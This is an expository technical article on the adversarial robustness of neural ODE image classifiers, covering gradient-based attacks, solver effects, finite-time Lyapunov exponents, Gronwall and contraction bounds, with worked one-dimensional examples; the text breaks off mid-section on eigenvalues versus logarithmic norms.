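# Adversarial robustness of neural ODE classifiers: how small input changes lead the dynamics to the wrong class

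## How a neural ODE classifies an input, and how it is attacked

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a neural network whose hidden state changes continuously in time, following a differential equation with learned parameters. It starts from an initial state, follows the equation up to an end time T, and outputs the state at that time, whereas most networks pass an input through a fixed stack of layers. Researchers use neural ODEs for physical systems, irregular time series, generative modelling and classification, which means assigning an input, such as a photograph, to one of several classes. As with other neural networks, an attacker can often make a neural ODE classifier give the wrong class by changing the input too slightly for a person to notice. Inputs altered in this way are called adversarial examples, and a classifier is adversarially robust to the extent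 that it still gives the right class after such changes.

### From the input to the class

The model owes its present form and name to Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*. Write $x(t)$ for the state at time $t$, a list of $d$ numbers. Then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x, t), \qquad x(0) = x_0,$$

where $f$ is itself a neural network. For every state and every moment, $f$ gives the direction and speed in which the state moves. The flow $\Phi_T$ is the map that takes an initial state $x_0$ to the state $x(T)$.

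An image classifier usually has ordinary layers on either side of this equation. *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Yan, Du and colleagues, 2019) tested a design in which a feature extractor made of convolutional layers turns the image into a stack of feature maps, which serves as the initial state. The ODE block carries this state to time $T = 1$. A readout, here one fully connected layer, then turns $x(T)$ into one score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. The readout is needed because the flow cannot change the number of coordinates, so it cannot reduce a state of several thousand numbers to the ten scores that a ten-class problem needs. With $E$ for the feature extractor, $R$ for the readout and $u$ for the image, the scores are $R(\Phi_T(E(u)))$.

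The feature extractor is optional. Kidger's doctoral thesis, *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022), describes a classifier whose initial state is the raw image, which has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. As with any other network, training adjusts the parameters of all the parts together until the scores match the labels of the training images.

Arguments about robustness often use the fact that two trajectories of a neural ODE that start at different states never occupy the same state at the same time. This follows from Picard's theorem, which guarantees exactly one trajectory from each initial state if $f$ is continuous in time and Lipschitz in the state. The Lipschitz condition means that some constant $C$ satisfies $\|f(x,t) - f(y,t)\| \le C\|x - y\|$ for all states $x$ and $y$ and all times $t$, and most neural networks in use meet it. The trajectories may still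 come very close together or move very far apart.

Neural ODEs perform respectably on small image classification problems but are unimpressive on large ones. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues measured a test error of 0.42% with 0.22 million parameters, against 0.41% for a comparable conventional network with 0.60 million. Kidger nevertheless advises against using neural ODEs for image classification and expects standard networks to do better. The appeal of neural ODEs is that more than a century of theory about differential equations can be used to describe how the network transforms its input, including how it affects small errors.

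### Residual networks and numerical solvers

The conventional network in that comparison was a residual network (ResNet), the closest relative of the neural ODE. Each of its layers adds a correction to the state it receives:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + f_k(x_k).$$

Now take the differential equation and solve it in the crudest way available, Euler's method, which treats the speed as constant over a short step of length $h$:

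$$x(t + h) \approx x(t) + h\, f(x(t), t).$$

With $h = 1$ the two formulas are the same, so a residual network is a neural ODE solved by Euler steps of size 1, with one layer per step. A neural ODE is the limit of a residual network as the number of layers grows and each layer's correction shrinks.

Trained ResNets correspond to neural ODEs less closely than the algebra suggests. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, proved that a deep ResNet need not be close to any ODE that smoothly interpolates its layers unless its weights vary gradually from layer to layer. In one of their examples, each of $N$ layers adds $\theta^2/N$ to the state, and the weight $\theta$ alternates between $+1$ and $-1$. Starting from 0, the ResNet outputs 1 at any depth. The ODE that interpolates smoothly between the weights outputs 1/3,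 because its weight also takes all the values between $-1$ and $+1$. ResNet trajectories can also cross, which is impossible in the exact flow of an ODE. On a line, for example, a single layer with $f(x) = -2x$ sends every $x$ to $-x$, so points jump over one another. Results about neural ODEs therefore do not automatically apply to ResNets.

In practice, a numerical solver approximates the solution of a neural ODE. A fixed-step solver divides the interval from 0 to T into steps chosen in advance. Yan and colleagues, for instance, used Euler's method with step size 0.1, which makes ten steps. More elaborate methods, such as the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, evaluate $f$ several times per step and make a much smaller error for the same step size. An adaptive solver chooses its steps as it goes. It estimates the error of each step, typically by comparing two formulas of different accuracy,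 and tries again with a shorter step if the estimate exceeds a preset tolerance. The tolerance usually has an absolute part and a part relative to the size of the state. The documentation of torchode, a solver library, reproduces the defaults of the widely used torchdiffeq package with an absolute tolerance of $10^{-9}$ and a relative one of $10^{-7}$. With these settings, the solver accepts an estimated error of about one part in ten million per step for a state coordinate near 1. The error at time T can be larger than the error in each step, because the dynamics may stretch early errors as they would any other small difference.

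The solver matters for robustness because a trained model can depend on it. In *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*, Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020) trained neural ODEs with various step sizes and then tested them with more accurate solvers. The change of solver made no clear difference to models trained with fine enough steps, but accuracy fell sharply for those trained with coarse steps. On a synthetic task, the computed trajectories crossed at a step size of 1/8, though not at 1/256. The weights of the coarsely trained models had adapted to the errors of one particular solver, so these models were discrete networks that could not validly be interpreted as differential equations. Ott and colleagues found a critical step size separating the two cases on all the datasets they tried, including MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). Theorems about continuous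 flows are therefore of little use for models trained with steps larger than the critical size.

### Equilibria, basins and the finite reading time

A ball rolling with friction over a landscape with three valleys has a state consisting of its position and velocity. If the ball is at rest at the bottom of a valley, it stays there. This state is an equilibrium, meaning that the dynamics do not change it (if $f$ depends on time, $f$ must be zero there at all times). The starting states from which the ball ends up in a given valley form that valley's basin of attraction. A ball balanced at rest on a hilltop is also in equilibrium, but the slightest push sends it away. The boundary between two basins consists of the starting states from which the ball would come to rest exactly on a hilltop.

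Without friction, a ball nudged from the bottom of a valley rolls back and forth forever without straying far. The bottom is a Lyapunov stable equilibrium, which means that for any distance you choose, however small, all states that start close enough to the equilibrium stay within that distance of it. With friction, the ball also settles back to the bottom. An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if it is Lyapunov stable and nearby states converge to it.

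A neural ODE can classify well without having a valley for each class that would make small pushes harmless. Ott and colleagues simulated a particle with friction in a landscape with three minima until it came to rest. They labelled each starting state by the minimum the particle reached and trained a neural ODE to predict the label. The model did well, but its learned dynamics had no attracting points, while the true system had three. It pushed the classes towards different regions of the state space instead. Ordinary training rewards correct labels on the training data, which many vector fields without valleys can produce.

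The readout also acts at a finite time T, whether or not the state has settled by then. Suppose the state is a single number with $dx/dt = -x$, so that every trajectory decays towards the asymptotically stable equilibrium at 0. Let $T = 1$, and let the readout give class A if $x(1) > 0.1$ and class B otherwise. A start at 1 ends at 0.37, in class A, while a start at 0.2 ends at 0.07, in class B, although both starts lie in the same basin. The decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes, is at a start of about 0.27, which is not on the edge of any basin. Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, make the same point about trained models, so they measure the growth of small differences up to time T (the finite-time Lyapunov exponent) rather than in the limit of infinite time.

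### What an attacker may change, and how

An adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is a change to the input $u$ that stays within a budget $\varepsilon$ in a stated norm, so $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$. The attack succeeds if the classifier gives the correct class for $u$ and a wrong one for $u + \delta$. A robustness figure can be interpreted only if both the norm and the budget are given. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. A common budget for colour photographs is $\ell_\infty$ with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, which lets each colour value of each pixel change by up to eight of its 256 brightness levels. These small changes can add up to a Euclidean length of 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1. Budgets are far larger for MNIST, where the digits are almost pure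 black and white; Yan and colleagues went up to 0.5.

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss, the quantity that training makes small, with respect to the input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, moving every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$u' = u + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_u \ell).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, usually from a random starting point, and moves the image back inside the perturbation budget whenever a step takes it outside. The Carlini–Wagner attack instead looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. It minimises the size of the perturbation together with a term that measures how far the correct class's score exceeds the highest other score.

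Other attacks need no gradient from the target model. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) adds and subtracts random perturbations and uses the resulting changes in loss to estimate which way to move the input. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on a different model and tries them on the target, which often works because separately trained networks tend to make similar mistakes. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, an image counts as robust only if all four fail. The set consists of two variants of PGD that set their own step sizes, a search for minimal perturbations, and a random search that uses no gradients.

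For a neural ODE, the gradient has to come back through the solver. One way is to differentiate every arithmetic step that the solver took. The alternative, which Chen and colleagues proposed for training, is to solve a second differential equation backwards in time. Let $a(t)$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the state at time $t$, written as a column. It obeys

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} a,$$

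and running this from T to 0 gives the gradient at the initial state; the chain rule then takes it through the feature extractor to the pixels. The cost adds up. A 20-step PGD attack needs 20 forward and 20 backward solves per image, and a backward solve takes about 0.8 times as many evaluations of $f$ as a forward one in Chen and colleagues' measurements (a corrected figure, since earlier versions of their paper put it at roughly half). Numerical error in either solve can also spoil the gradient, which is one route to gradient masking, where gradient-based attacks fail although adversarial examples exist nearby.

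Such tests usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. This figure can only overstate robustness, since a better attack might succeed where this one failed. The results in *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* (2025) show how hard such figures are to interpret. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, its neural ODE keeps 56.8% accuracy under FGSM, 59.9% under PGD, 58.0% under APGD (one of the self-tuning variants in AutoAttack) and 75.0% under BIM, which is essentially PGD without the random start. If the budgets are equal, the attacks that take many steps should reduce accuracy at least as much as FGSM, which takes only one, but here they reduce it less. Either the multi-step attacks had poor settings or the gradients did not point toward effective perturbations. It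 is safest to treat the lowest figure, 56.8%, as an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy at this budget.

The standard defence is adversarial training. At each step, the developer attacks the current model, then trains it on the perturbed images with their correct labels to minimise the loss at the worst perturbation the attack could find. Yan and colleagues also tried training on images with random noise, but such noise spreads over all directions and seldom moves an image far in the few directions to which a classifier is most sensitive.

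### From pixels to the initial state

An attacker changes pixels, but the differential equation acts on the initial state, and between the two stands the feature extractor. A pixel perturbation $\delta$ reaches the ODE as

$$\Delta x(0) = E(u + \delta) - E(u),$$

and the only general limit on its size is $\|\Delta x(0)\| \le K\|\delta\|$, where $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of the extractor, the largest factor by which it can stretch a difference. Two classifiers with identical dynamics, one with $K = 1$ and the other with $K = 10$, can face initial perturbations that differ tenfold under the same pixel budget. Yan and colleagues relied on weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to keep this stretching in check. That discourages a large $K$ but does not put a number on it.

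Conversely, a perturbation applied directly to the state may not correspond to any image, because the extractor's outputs usually fill only part of the state space. A model can therefore appear fragile when its state is perturbed, even if no attacker could make it fail by changing the image. Perturbing the input and perturbing the initial state are the same only when the input itself is the initial state, as in Kidger's example and in Kuehn and Wöhrer's two-dimensional experiments.

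## How a small input difference grows into a different class

Once a perturbed image has produced a perturbed initial state, the differential equation determines what becomes of the difference. One equation on a line is enough to show how a small change can end in a different class:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x - x^3.$$

The state stands still at −1, 0 and 1. Between 0 and 1 the right-hand side is positive, so the state rises towards 1. Between −1 and 0 it is negative, so the state falls towards −1. The equilibria at −1 and 1 are asymptotically stable, which makes the equation bistable, while 0 is like the hilltop between two valleys. Let the class be the sign of $x(T)$, with $T = 5$. No trajectory passes through 0, so the decision boundary lies at 0 and coincides with the edge between the two basins. The exact solution is

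$$x(T) = \frac{x_0\, e^{T}}{\sqrt{1 + x_0^2\,(e^{2T} - 1)}}.$$

Trajectories that start at 0.05 and −0.05 end near 0.99 and −0.99. The flow increases the difference between them from 0.1 to 1.98, almost the full distance between the two stable states.

*Engineered Ordinary Differential Equations as Classification Algorithm (EODECA)* (Marino, Buffoni and colleagues, 2023) describes a working image classifier that contains the same equation. Each pixel has its own state $x$, which changes at the rate $-4\gamma(x^2 - a^2)x$ plus a linear influence from the other pixels. With $\gamma = 1/4$, $a = 1$ and no influence from the other pixels, this rate is $x - x^3$.

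### The variational equation and the finite-time Lyapunov exponent

Take a trajectory $x(t)$ and a neighbour $x(t) + \xi(t)$. Both obey the same equation, and subtracting one from the other gives

$$\frac{d\xi}{dt} = f(x + \xi, t) - f(x, t) \approx Df(x(t), t)\,\xi,$$

where $Df$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of $f$ with respect to the state. The approximation drops terms of order $\|\xi\|^2$, so it holds only while the difference is small. It is linear in $\xi$, which means that a single matrix turns every tiny initial difference into the corresponding final one: $\xi(T) = Y(T)\,\xi(0)$. This matrix solves the variational equation

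$$\frac{dY}{dt} = Df(x(t))\,Y, \qquad Y(0) = I,$$

and $Y(T)$ is the derivative of the flow map $\Phi_T$ at the initial state. The Jacobian changes along the trajectory, so finding $Y(T)$ requires the whole path from 0 to $T$.

The norm $\|Y(T)\|$ is the factor by which the flow stretches a tiny perturbation in the most sensitive direction. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent (FTLE), in the form that Kuehn and Wöhrer use, turns this factor into an average exponential rate:

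$$\lambda = \frac{1}{T}\ln\|Y(T)\|.$$

If $\lambda$ is positive, at least one tiny perturbation is larger at time $T$ than at the start, and if $\lambda$ is negative, all of them have shrunk. With Euler steps of length $h$, $Y(T)$ becomes a product of matrices $I + h\,Df(x_k)$, one for each step, just as the Jacobian of a residual network is the product of its layers' Jacobians. A perturbation can therefore grow in the early steps and shrink in the later ones, and $\lambda$ measures only the net change.

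The same matrix, $Y(T)$, determines how large a gradient an attacker can use, so a flow that shrinks small differences also shrinks the gradient. The backward equation for the loss gradient $a(t)$ gives $a(0) = Y(T)^{\top} a(T)$, so the gradient at the initial state is at most $e^{\lambda T}$ times as large as at the end state.

In the bistable example, $Df$ is the number $1 - 3x^2$ and $Y(T)$ has a closed form:

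$$Y(T) = \frac{e^{T}}{\left(1 + x_0^2\,(e^{2T} - 1)\right)^{3/2}}.$$

At $x_0 = 0$ and $T = 5$, the derivative of the final state with respect to $x_0$ is $e^5 \approx 148$, so the finite-time Lyapunov exponent (FTLE) is exactly 1. The derivative falls quickly as $x_0$ moves away from 0 in either direction.

### Gronwall's bound

The variational equation describes tiny differences along one trajectory. Gronwall's inequality covers differences of any size. Suppose that $f$ has Lipschitz constant $C$. The distance between two states can then grow at a rate of at most $C$, and, as Purohit (2023), in *Ortho-ODE*, states the result for neural ODEs,

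$$\|\tilde{x}(T) - x(T)\| \le e^{CT}\,\|\tilde{x}(0) - x(0)\|.$$

The bound is correct but seldom useful. On the interval from −1 to 1, the slope $1 - 3x^2$ ranges from −2 to 1, so $C = 2$ and the bound allows a stretching factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. For the starts at 0.05 and −0.05, it allows a final distance of about 2,200, although no two states in the interval are more than 2 apart. The value $C = 2$ comes from the slope near −1 and 1, where the dynamics shrink differences fastest. A Lipschitz constant depends on the size of the slope but not its sign, so rapid convergence raises the bound as much as rapid divergence would. Because the exponent is never negative, the bound can never prove that a difference shrinks.

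Counting only the part of the velocity difference that pushes two states apart gives a better constant. De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation*, look for a number $\delta$ such that

$$\langle f(x) - f(y),\, x - y\rangle \le \delta\,\|x - y\|^2$$

for all states, and this replaces $e^{CT}$ by $e^{\delta T}$. In the example, $\delta = 1$ and the factor is 148, which matches the true stretching at 0. (A negative $\delta$ would mean contraction, which belongs to stability theory proper.) This is still a worst case over all states. It applies the stretching at 0 to a start at 0.5, where the flow in fact shrinks small differences by a factor of nearly 3,000.

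For a trained network, $C$ is also unknown, and Yan and colleagues considered it very difficult to bound directly. Multiplying the norms of the layers gives a valid value, but it is usually too large. Because $C$ is in the exponent of the bound, overestimating it by 1 makes the bound 148 times looser when $T = 5$.

Purohit built the dynamics from orthogonal convolutional layers, which keep $C$ low. The model's accuracy differed from an ordinary neural ODE's by less than three percentage points, in either direction, under the FGSM and PGD attacks he tried on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Lowering the bound on growth evidently need not change the growth an attacker can produce. Purohit's argument also assumes that clean and adversarial images give nearby initial states, which depends on the feature extractor and not on the dynamics.

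### Distance to the boundary

In the example, an attacker must shift the initial state by $|x_0|$ to change the class. The variational equation gives another estimate, $x(T)/Y(T)$, the end state divided by its derivative with respect to the initial state. This estimate would be exact if the end state were a linear function of the initial state.

| Start $x_0$ | End $x(5)$ | Derivative $Y(5)$ | FTLE | Shift needed, linear estimate | Shift needed, actual |
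|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 148 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.83 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.032 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.35 | −0.21 | 2.8 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.9999 | 0.00036 | −1.58 | about 2,750 | 0.5 |

At an initial state of 0.05, the derivative of the flow map is 0.35 and the FTLE is negative, so the flow locally dampens perturbations. Yet a shift of just over 0.05 toward the decision boundary changes the class. The linear estimate of the necessary shift is 56 times too large because it uses only the slope at 0.05, while the slope reaches 148 between 0.05 and −0.05. Whether a given perturbation budget is enough to change the class depends on the distance from the initial state to the decision boundary.

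Increasing the integration time $T$ shrinks the region where the finite-time Lyapunov exponent (FTLE) is positive, but it doesn't make the classifier safer. At $T = 5$, the FTLE is positive for starting points within 0.035 of the boundary. At $T = 10$, it is positive only within 0.0013, but a starting point that was 0.05 from the boundary is still exactly 0.05 from it. A single FTLE value is therefore a poor measure of safety, although a map of the FTLE over many starting points can show where the boundary runs, as Kuehn and Wöhrer's maps of trained models do.

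An attack can succeed even when the gradient is small. In the example, the derivative is positive everywhere, so its sign always gives the right direction. FGSM uses only the sign, so it succeeds from a starting input of 0.05 with any budget slightly above 0.05. The gradient can become unreliable when it falls below the numerical error. At $T = 12$, the derivative at 0.5 is about $3 \times 10^{-10}$, below torchdiffeq's default absolute tolerance of $10^{-9}$. In a model with thousands of coordinates, a gradient of that size may point in a direction that is mostly solver error, which can cause gradient masking.

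Attackers can also handle a curved flow map by taking several short steps. *Standalone Neural ODEs with Sensitivity Analysis* (2022) describes an attack that uses the linearised equation to predict how a small input change alters the output, and moves through a chain of nearby inputs until the label changes. For most models trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent, this attack succeeded considerably more often than established iterative attacks. Each linear prediction needs to be accurate only over one short step, even where a single prediction over the whole distance would be badly wrong.

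### Convergence completes the error

Suppose an attacker shifts the initial state from 0.05 to −0.01. The state is still at −0.07 at time 2, but it reaches −0.48 at time 4, −0.83 at time 5 and −0.97 at time 6. Near −1 the slope is −2, so small deviations from the wrong end state decay as $e^{-2t}$, exactly as they would around the correct one. Asymptotic stability brings the state back to the equilibrium whose basin it is in. Once the attack has moved the state into the wrong basin, the convergence that was supposed to absorb small errors takes it to the wrong equilibrium.

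On the undisturbed path from 0.05, the shift needed to change the class grows with time. It is 0.05 at time 0, 0.13 at time 1, 0.35 at time 2, 0.71 at time 3, and 0.99 at time 5. A shift of 0.06 changes the class at time 0 but would not change it at time 1. The initial state is therefore the most vulnerable, and it is also the only state that an attacker can perturb directly by changing pixels.

The end state reveals little about how close to the class boundary a trajectory started. Trajectories that start at 0.05 and 0.5 end at 0.991 and 0.9999, so a readout that treats closeness to an equilibrium as confidence would rate them almost the same. A trajectory that heads to the wrong equilibrium looks equally certain if it has time to settle.

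Pacifico, Fanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating velocity fields with planted point attractors via Neural-ODEs for classification purposes*, trained models that show this settling. They fix one equilibrium per class in advance, train the vector field to carry each input to the equilibrium of its class, and assign the class whose equilibrium is nearest to the end state. The construction guarantees that these points are equilibria, but their stability depends on the trained weights. On a task with two interleaved spirals in the plane, both equilibria were stable after training. With $T = 1.2$, 36% of test inputs kept the same label throughout, and the median time of the last label change was 0.12, a tenth of the way through.

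However, the class is not always decided early. When Pacifico and colleagues wound the spirals twice around each other instead of once, the share of test inputs whose label switched between right and wrong at least twice rose from 8% to 40%, and the last changes were spread over the whole interval. The vector field does not depend on time, so the initial state alone determines the basin, and the switches do not mean that states moved between basins. A state on a winding path may pass closer to the wrong equilibrium on its way to the right one.

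### Clean inputs that settle wrongly

A neural ODE can settle on the wrong class in two ways. An attacker may push a correctly classified input over the boundary, as above, or a clean input may start on the wrong side because training misplaced the boundary or the feature extractor gave the image a misleading initial state. The trajectories look alike from then on, but the remedies differ. The attacked input needed a wider margin, while the clean one needs a different boundary or initial state. Making the equilibria more stable helps in neither case.

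Longer integration does not correct the errors on clean inputs either, at least on the double spirals. Pacifico and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 93.9% at the training time of 2.4, and 93.85% when they ran the same model to time 30. However, some errors at time $T$ come from trajectories that have not yet settled. On the single spirals, the researchers plotted 40 test trajectories that had changed label and eventually reached the correct equilibrium, and 4 were still on the wrong side at time $T$.

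An input can also end in a state that belongs to no class. *Stable Attractors for Neural networks classification via Ordinary Differential Equations (SA-nODE)* (Marino, Buffoni and colleagues, 2023) tested another classifier, in which each pixel has two stable states and each class has one pattern of pixels planted as a stable state of the whole system. Of 10,000 clean MNIST test images, 9,776 reached the correct pattern exactly and another 30 matched it in at least 95% of the pixels. The other 194 did neither, and one of them ended in a mixture of the patterns for three and seven. *Deterministic versus stochastic dynamical classifiers* (2024) likewise allows for spurious attractors, which are unplanted stable states, and for states that have not converged by time $T$. It compares the end state with every planted pattern, so an incomplete match can still count as correct.

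Random noise can also push inputs over the boundary. SA-nODE was trained on images of letters with 30% of the pixels corrupted, and test images with up to that much noise reached the right pattern. With 40% or more, the average error levelled off above zero because some images reached the right pattern and others never did. The published histogram for 60% noise sets every nonzero error to 1, so it shows that many images succeeded and many failed, but not how far from the right pattern the failed ones settled.

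Only small experiments have tested whether misclassified clean inputs lie closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. Pacifico and colleagues trained a planar model to separate a disk from the ring around it. The model misclassified 12–13% of test points within a distance of 0.1 from the circle where the two classes meet, against 2–4% elsewhere. At these rates, between half and three quarters of all errors fall inside this strip, which covers about 28% of the area, and the rest lie farther from the circle.

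*On the approximation of basins of attraction using deep neural networks* (2021) reports a related result for networks trained to predict which basin a starting point belongs to. Accuracy fell where the basin boundaries were fractal, meaning intricate at every scale, and class probabilities near 0.5 marked points close to a boundary. Both results suggest that errors on unperturbed inputs are more common near boundaries. Neither result shows this for images. Pacifico and colleagues also measured distance from the true class boundary, whereas an attacker has to cross the learned one. If images that settle in the wrong class do lie near the learned boundary, a small shift would also be enough to move them to the correct class.

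### Trajectories that never cross can still separate

Yan and colleagues argued that neural ODEs have an intrinsic robustness that convolutional networks lack, because their trajectories never meet. In one dimension, a trajectory $z_1$ that starts between $z_2$ and $z_3$ must stay between them. Any perturbation of $z_1(0)$ smaller than the distance to the nearer neighbour therefore moves the end state by at most $|z_3(T) - z_2(T)|$. De Marinis and colleagues repeat the argument in their survey of earlier work.

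The inequality is correct on a line, but it guarantees little. In the bistable example, if the start is 0.05 and its neighbours are −0.01 and 0.11, the neighbours end at −0.83 and 0.998. The end state may therefore move by up to 1.83, which is enough to change the class. The argument gives a useful guarantee only if the two neighbours end up close together or in the same class, and the fact that trajectories don't cross doesn't ensure either.

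In two dimensions the inequality fails. For example, we can add a second coordinate that decays, $dy/dt = -y$, and keep the sign of $x$ as the class. Trajectories that start at $(0.05, 0.1)$ and $(0.05, -0.1)$, on either side of $(0.05, 0)$, end only 0.0013 apart. Shifting the initial state from $(0.05, 0)$ to $(-0.01, 0)$, a distance of 0.06, moves the end state by 1.82 and changes the class, whereas the one-dimensional argument would limit the effect of any perturbation smaller than 0.1 to 0.0013. The trajectories do not cross, but the shift is in a direction in which the two neighbours do not enclose the perturbed state. An initial state with thousands of coordinates has many such directions.

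Kuehn and Wöhrer also point out that two inputs on the same trajectory can receive different classes, as the starting points 1 and 0.2 did in the earlier example of simple decay.

Non-crossing prevents trajectories from merging, but it does not guarantee that a small perturbation stays small. For a vector field with Lipschitz constant $C$, two trajectories that start a distance $\Delta$ apart are still at least $e^{-CT}\Delta$ apart at time $T$. Chaotic systems such as Lorenz's model of convection obey the same uniqueness theorem, yet their nearby trajectories separate exponentially.

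Convolutional networks also have a bound on how far an input change can move the output. Convolutions and the usual activation functions are Lipschitz, so the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants gives such a bound, often about as loose as the one Gronwall's inequality gives for a neural ODE. Yan and colleagues measured higher accuracy under attack for their neural ODEs than for comparable convolutional networks, but the existence of a bound can't explain that difference because both kinds of network have one.

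The disk and the ring were harder to classify because trajectories cannot cross. A flow in the plane deforms the plane without tearing it, so the set of starting points that end on the disk's side of the dividing line cannot lie entirely inside the ring. It has to extend outwards through the ring, and the ring points in that strip, however thin, receive the wrong class. The planar model of Pacifico and colleagues averaged 93.4% test accuracy over six runs. Adding a third coordinate, set to 0 for every input, raised the average to 99.5%. The disk's trajectories then went below the plane and passed underneath the ring.

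## What stability theory guarantees and what it leaves open

The uniqueness of trajectories does not usefully limit how far a perturbation can move the end state. Stability theory defines stronger properties, and several groups have designed classifiers around them. A property protects an input against attack only if it yields a radius within which no perturbation changes the class. Lyapunov stability, asymptotic stability and contraction, listed from weakest to strongest, differ mainly in how close they come to providing that radius.

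### Stability near an equilibrium

Lyapunov stability guarantees that a safe distance around the equilibrium exists for every tolerance, but leaves its size open. Take

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -(x+1)(x-1+\eta)(x-1)$$

with a small positive number $\eta$. The equilibria are $-1$, $1-\eta$ and $1$, and the one at 1 is asymptotically stable however small $\eta$ is. With $\eta = 0.001$, a downward push of 0.0011 sends a state resting at 1 all the way to −1. In the earlier equation, $dx/dt = x - x^3$, a state resting at 1 withstands any downward push smaller than 1. Both equilibria satisfy the same definition.

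Asymptotic stability also guarantees convergence to the equilibrium, but only from states inside its basin of attraction, and finding the edge of the basin is a separate problem. Theorems about neural ODEs are often local too. *Structure-Preserving Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Stiff Systems* (2025), for example, splits the vector field into a linear part and a neural network. If the eigenvalues of the linear part all have real parts below some negative number, and the network has a sufficiently small Lipschitz constant near an equilibrium, then that equilibrium is Lyapunov stable. The theorem does not give the size of the neighbourhood.

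An image's initial state may also be far from any equilibrium, and the readout uses the state at time T, when it may not have settled yet. A guarantee for such inputs has to compare the clean and perturbed trajectories.

### The logarithmic norm and contraction

Write $J$ for the Jacobian $Df$ along a trajectory. A tiny difference $\xi$ obeys $d\xi/dt = J\xi$, so its squared length changes at the rate

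$$\frac{d}{dt}\|\xi\|^2 = 2\,\xi^{\top} J\,\xi = \xi^{\top}(J + J^{\top})\,\xi \le 2\mu(J)\,\|\xi\|^2, \qquad \mu(J) = \lambda_{\max}\!\left(\frac{J + J^{\top}}{2}\right).$$

The number $\mu(J)$, the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of $J$, is the logarithmic norm for Euclidean length. It is the fastest rate at which any difference can grow at that instant. The antisymmetric part of $J$ drops out because it only turns $\xi$ without changing its length. If $\mu(J) \le \mu$ at all states and times, dividing by $\|\xi\|^2$ and integrating gives

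$$\|\xi(T)\| \le e^{\mu T}\,\|\xi(0)\|.$$

The finite-time Lyapunov exponent therefore cannot exceed $\mu$. The same bound holds for two trajectories at any distance, because $f(x) - f(y)$ equals the average Jacobian on the segment from $y$ to $x$, multiplied by $x - y$. De Marinis and colleagues use this $\mu$, maximised over all states, in place of the Lipschitz constant. *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (2024) notes that the method works for rates of any sign.

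When $\mu$ is negative, the system is contracting, meaning the distance between any two trajectories shrinks at least as fast as $e^{\mu t}$. This applies to the clean and perturbed trajectories, so contraction limits the effect of an attack without requiring any analysis of equilibria or basins. When $\mu = 0$, the flow is non-expansive, so the distance between trajectories never grows.

The value of $\mu$ depends on how one measures distance. For a general norm, *Separability of Lyapunov Functions for Contractive Monotone Systems* (2016) defines it as

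$$\mu(J) = \lim_{h \to 0^+} \frac{\|I + hJ\| - 1}{h},$$

the growth rate over one very short Euler step. Most work on contraction uses Euclidean length, although pixel budgets are usually in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. *Incremental stability in $p=1$ and $p=\infty$* (2026) constructs neural ODEs that are non-expansive by design in the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms.

For a network with $dx/dt = \sigma(Ax + b)$, the Jacobian is $DA$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of the activation function $\sigma$. These slopes change with the state, so a negative $\mu(A)$ is not enough to guarantee that differences shrink. In *Contractivity of Neural ODEs*, Guglielmi, De Marinis and colleagues (2024) compute the largest $\mu(DA)$ over all slopes between a minimum $m$ and 1. One of their examples is a three-dimensional system with time-dependent weights. With the same weights, the bound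 on the stretching factor up to $T = 2$ is 0.87 for $m = 0.5$, which guarantees that differences shrink, and 3.48 for $m = 0.01$, which does not. In *Stability of neural ordinary differential equations*, De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues write that the worst-case rate in trained image classifiers is "positive and not small".

Some vector fields are non-expansive whatever their weights. *Structure preserving deep learning* (2020) proves this for

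$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -A^{\top}\sigma(Ax + b)$$

when the slopes of $\sigma$ lie between 0 and 1. The Jacobian is $-A^{\top}DA$, a symmetric matrix without positive eigenvalues, so $\mu \le 0$ everywhere.

A numerical solver can fail to preserve contraction. For $dx/dt = -10x$, an explicit Euler step of size $h$ multiplies the difference between two solutions by $1 - 10h$, so the difference grows in magnitude if $h$ exceeds 0.2. Some implicit methods, such as implicit Euler, preserve contraction at any step size but require more computation per step.

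### Why eigenvalues are not enough

Several stability arguments for neural ODEs use the eigenvalues of the Jacobian instead of its logarithmic norm. The two can disagree badly, as with the constant Jacobian

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 10 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

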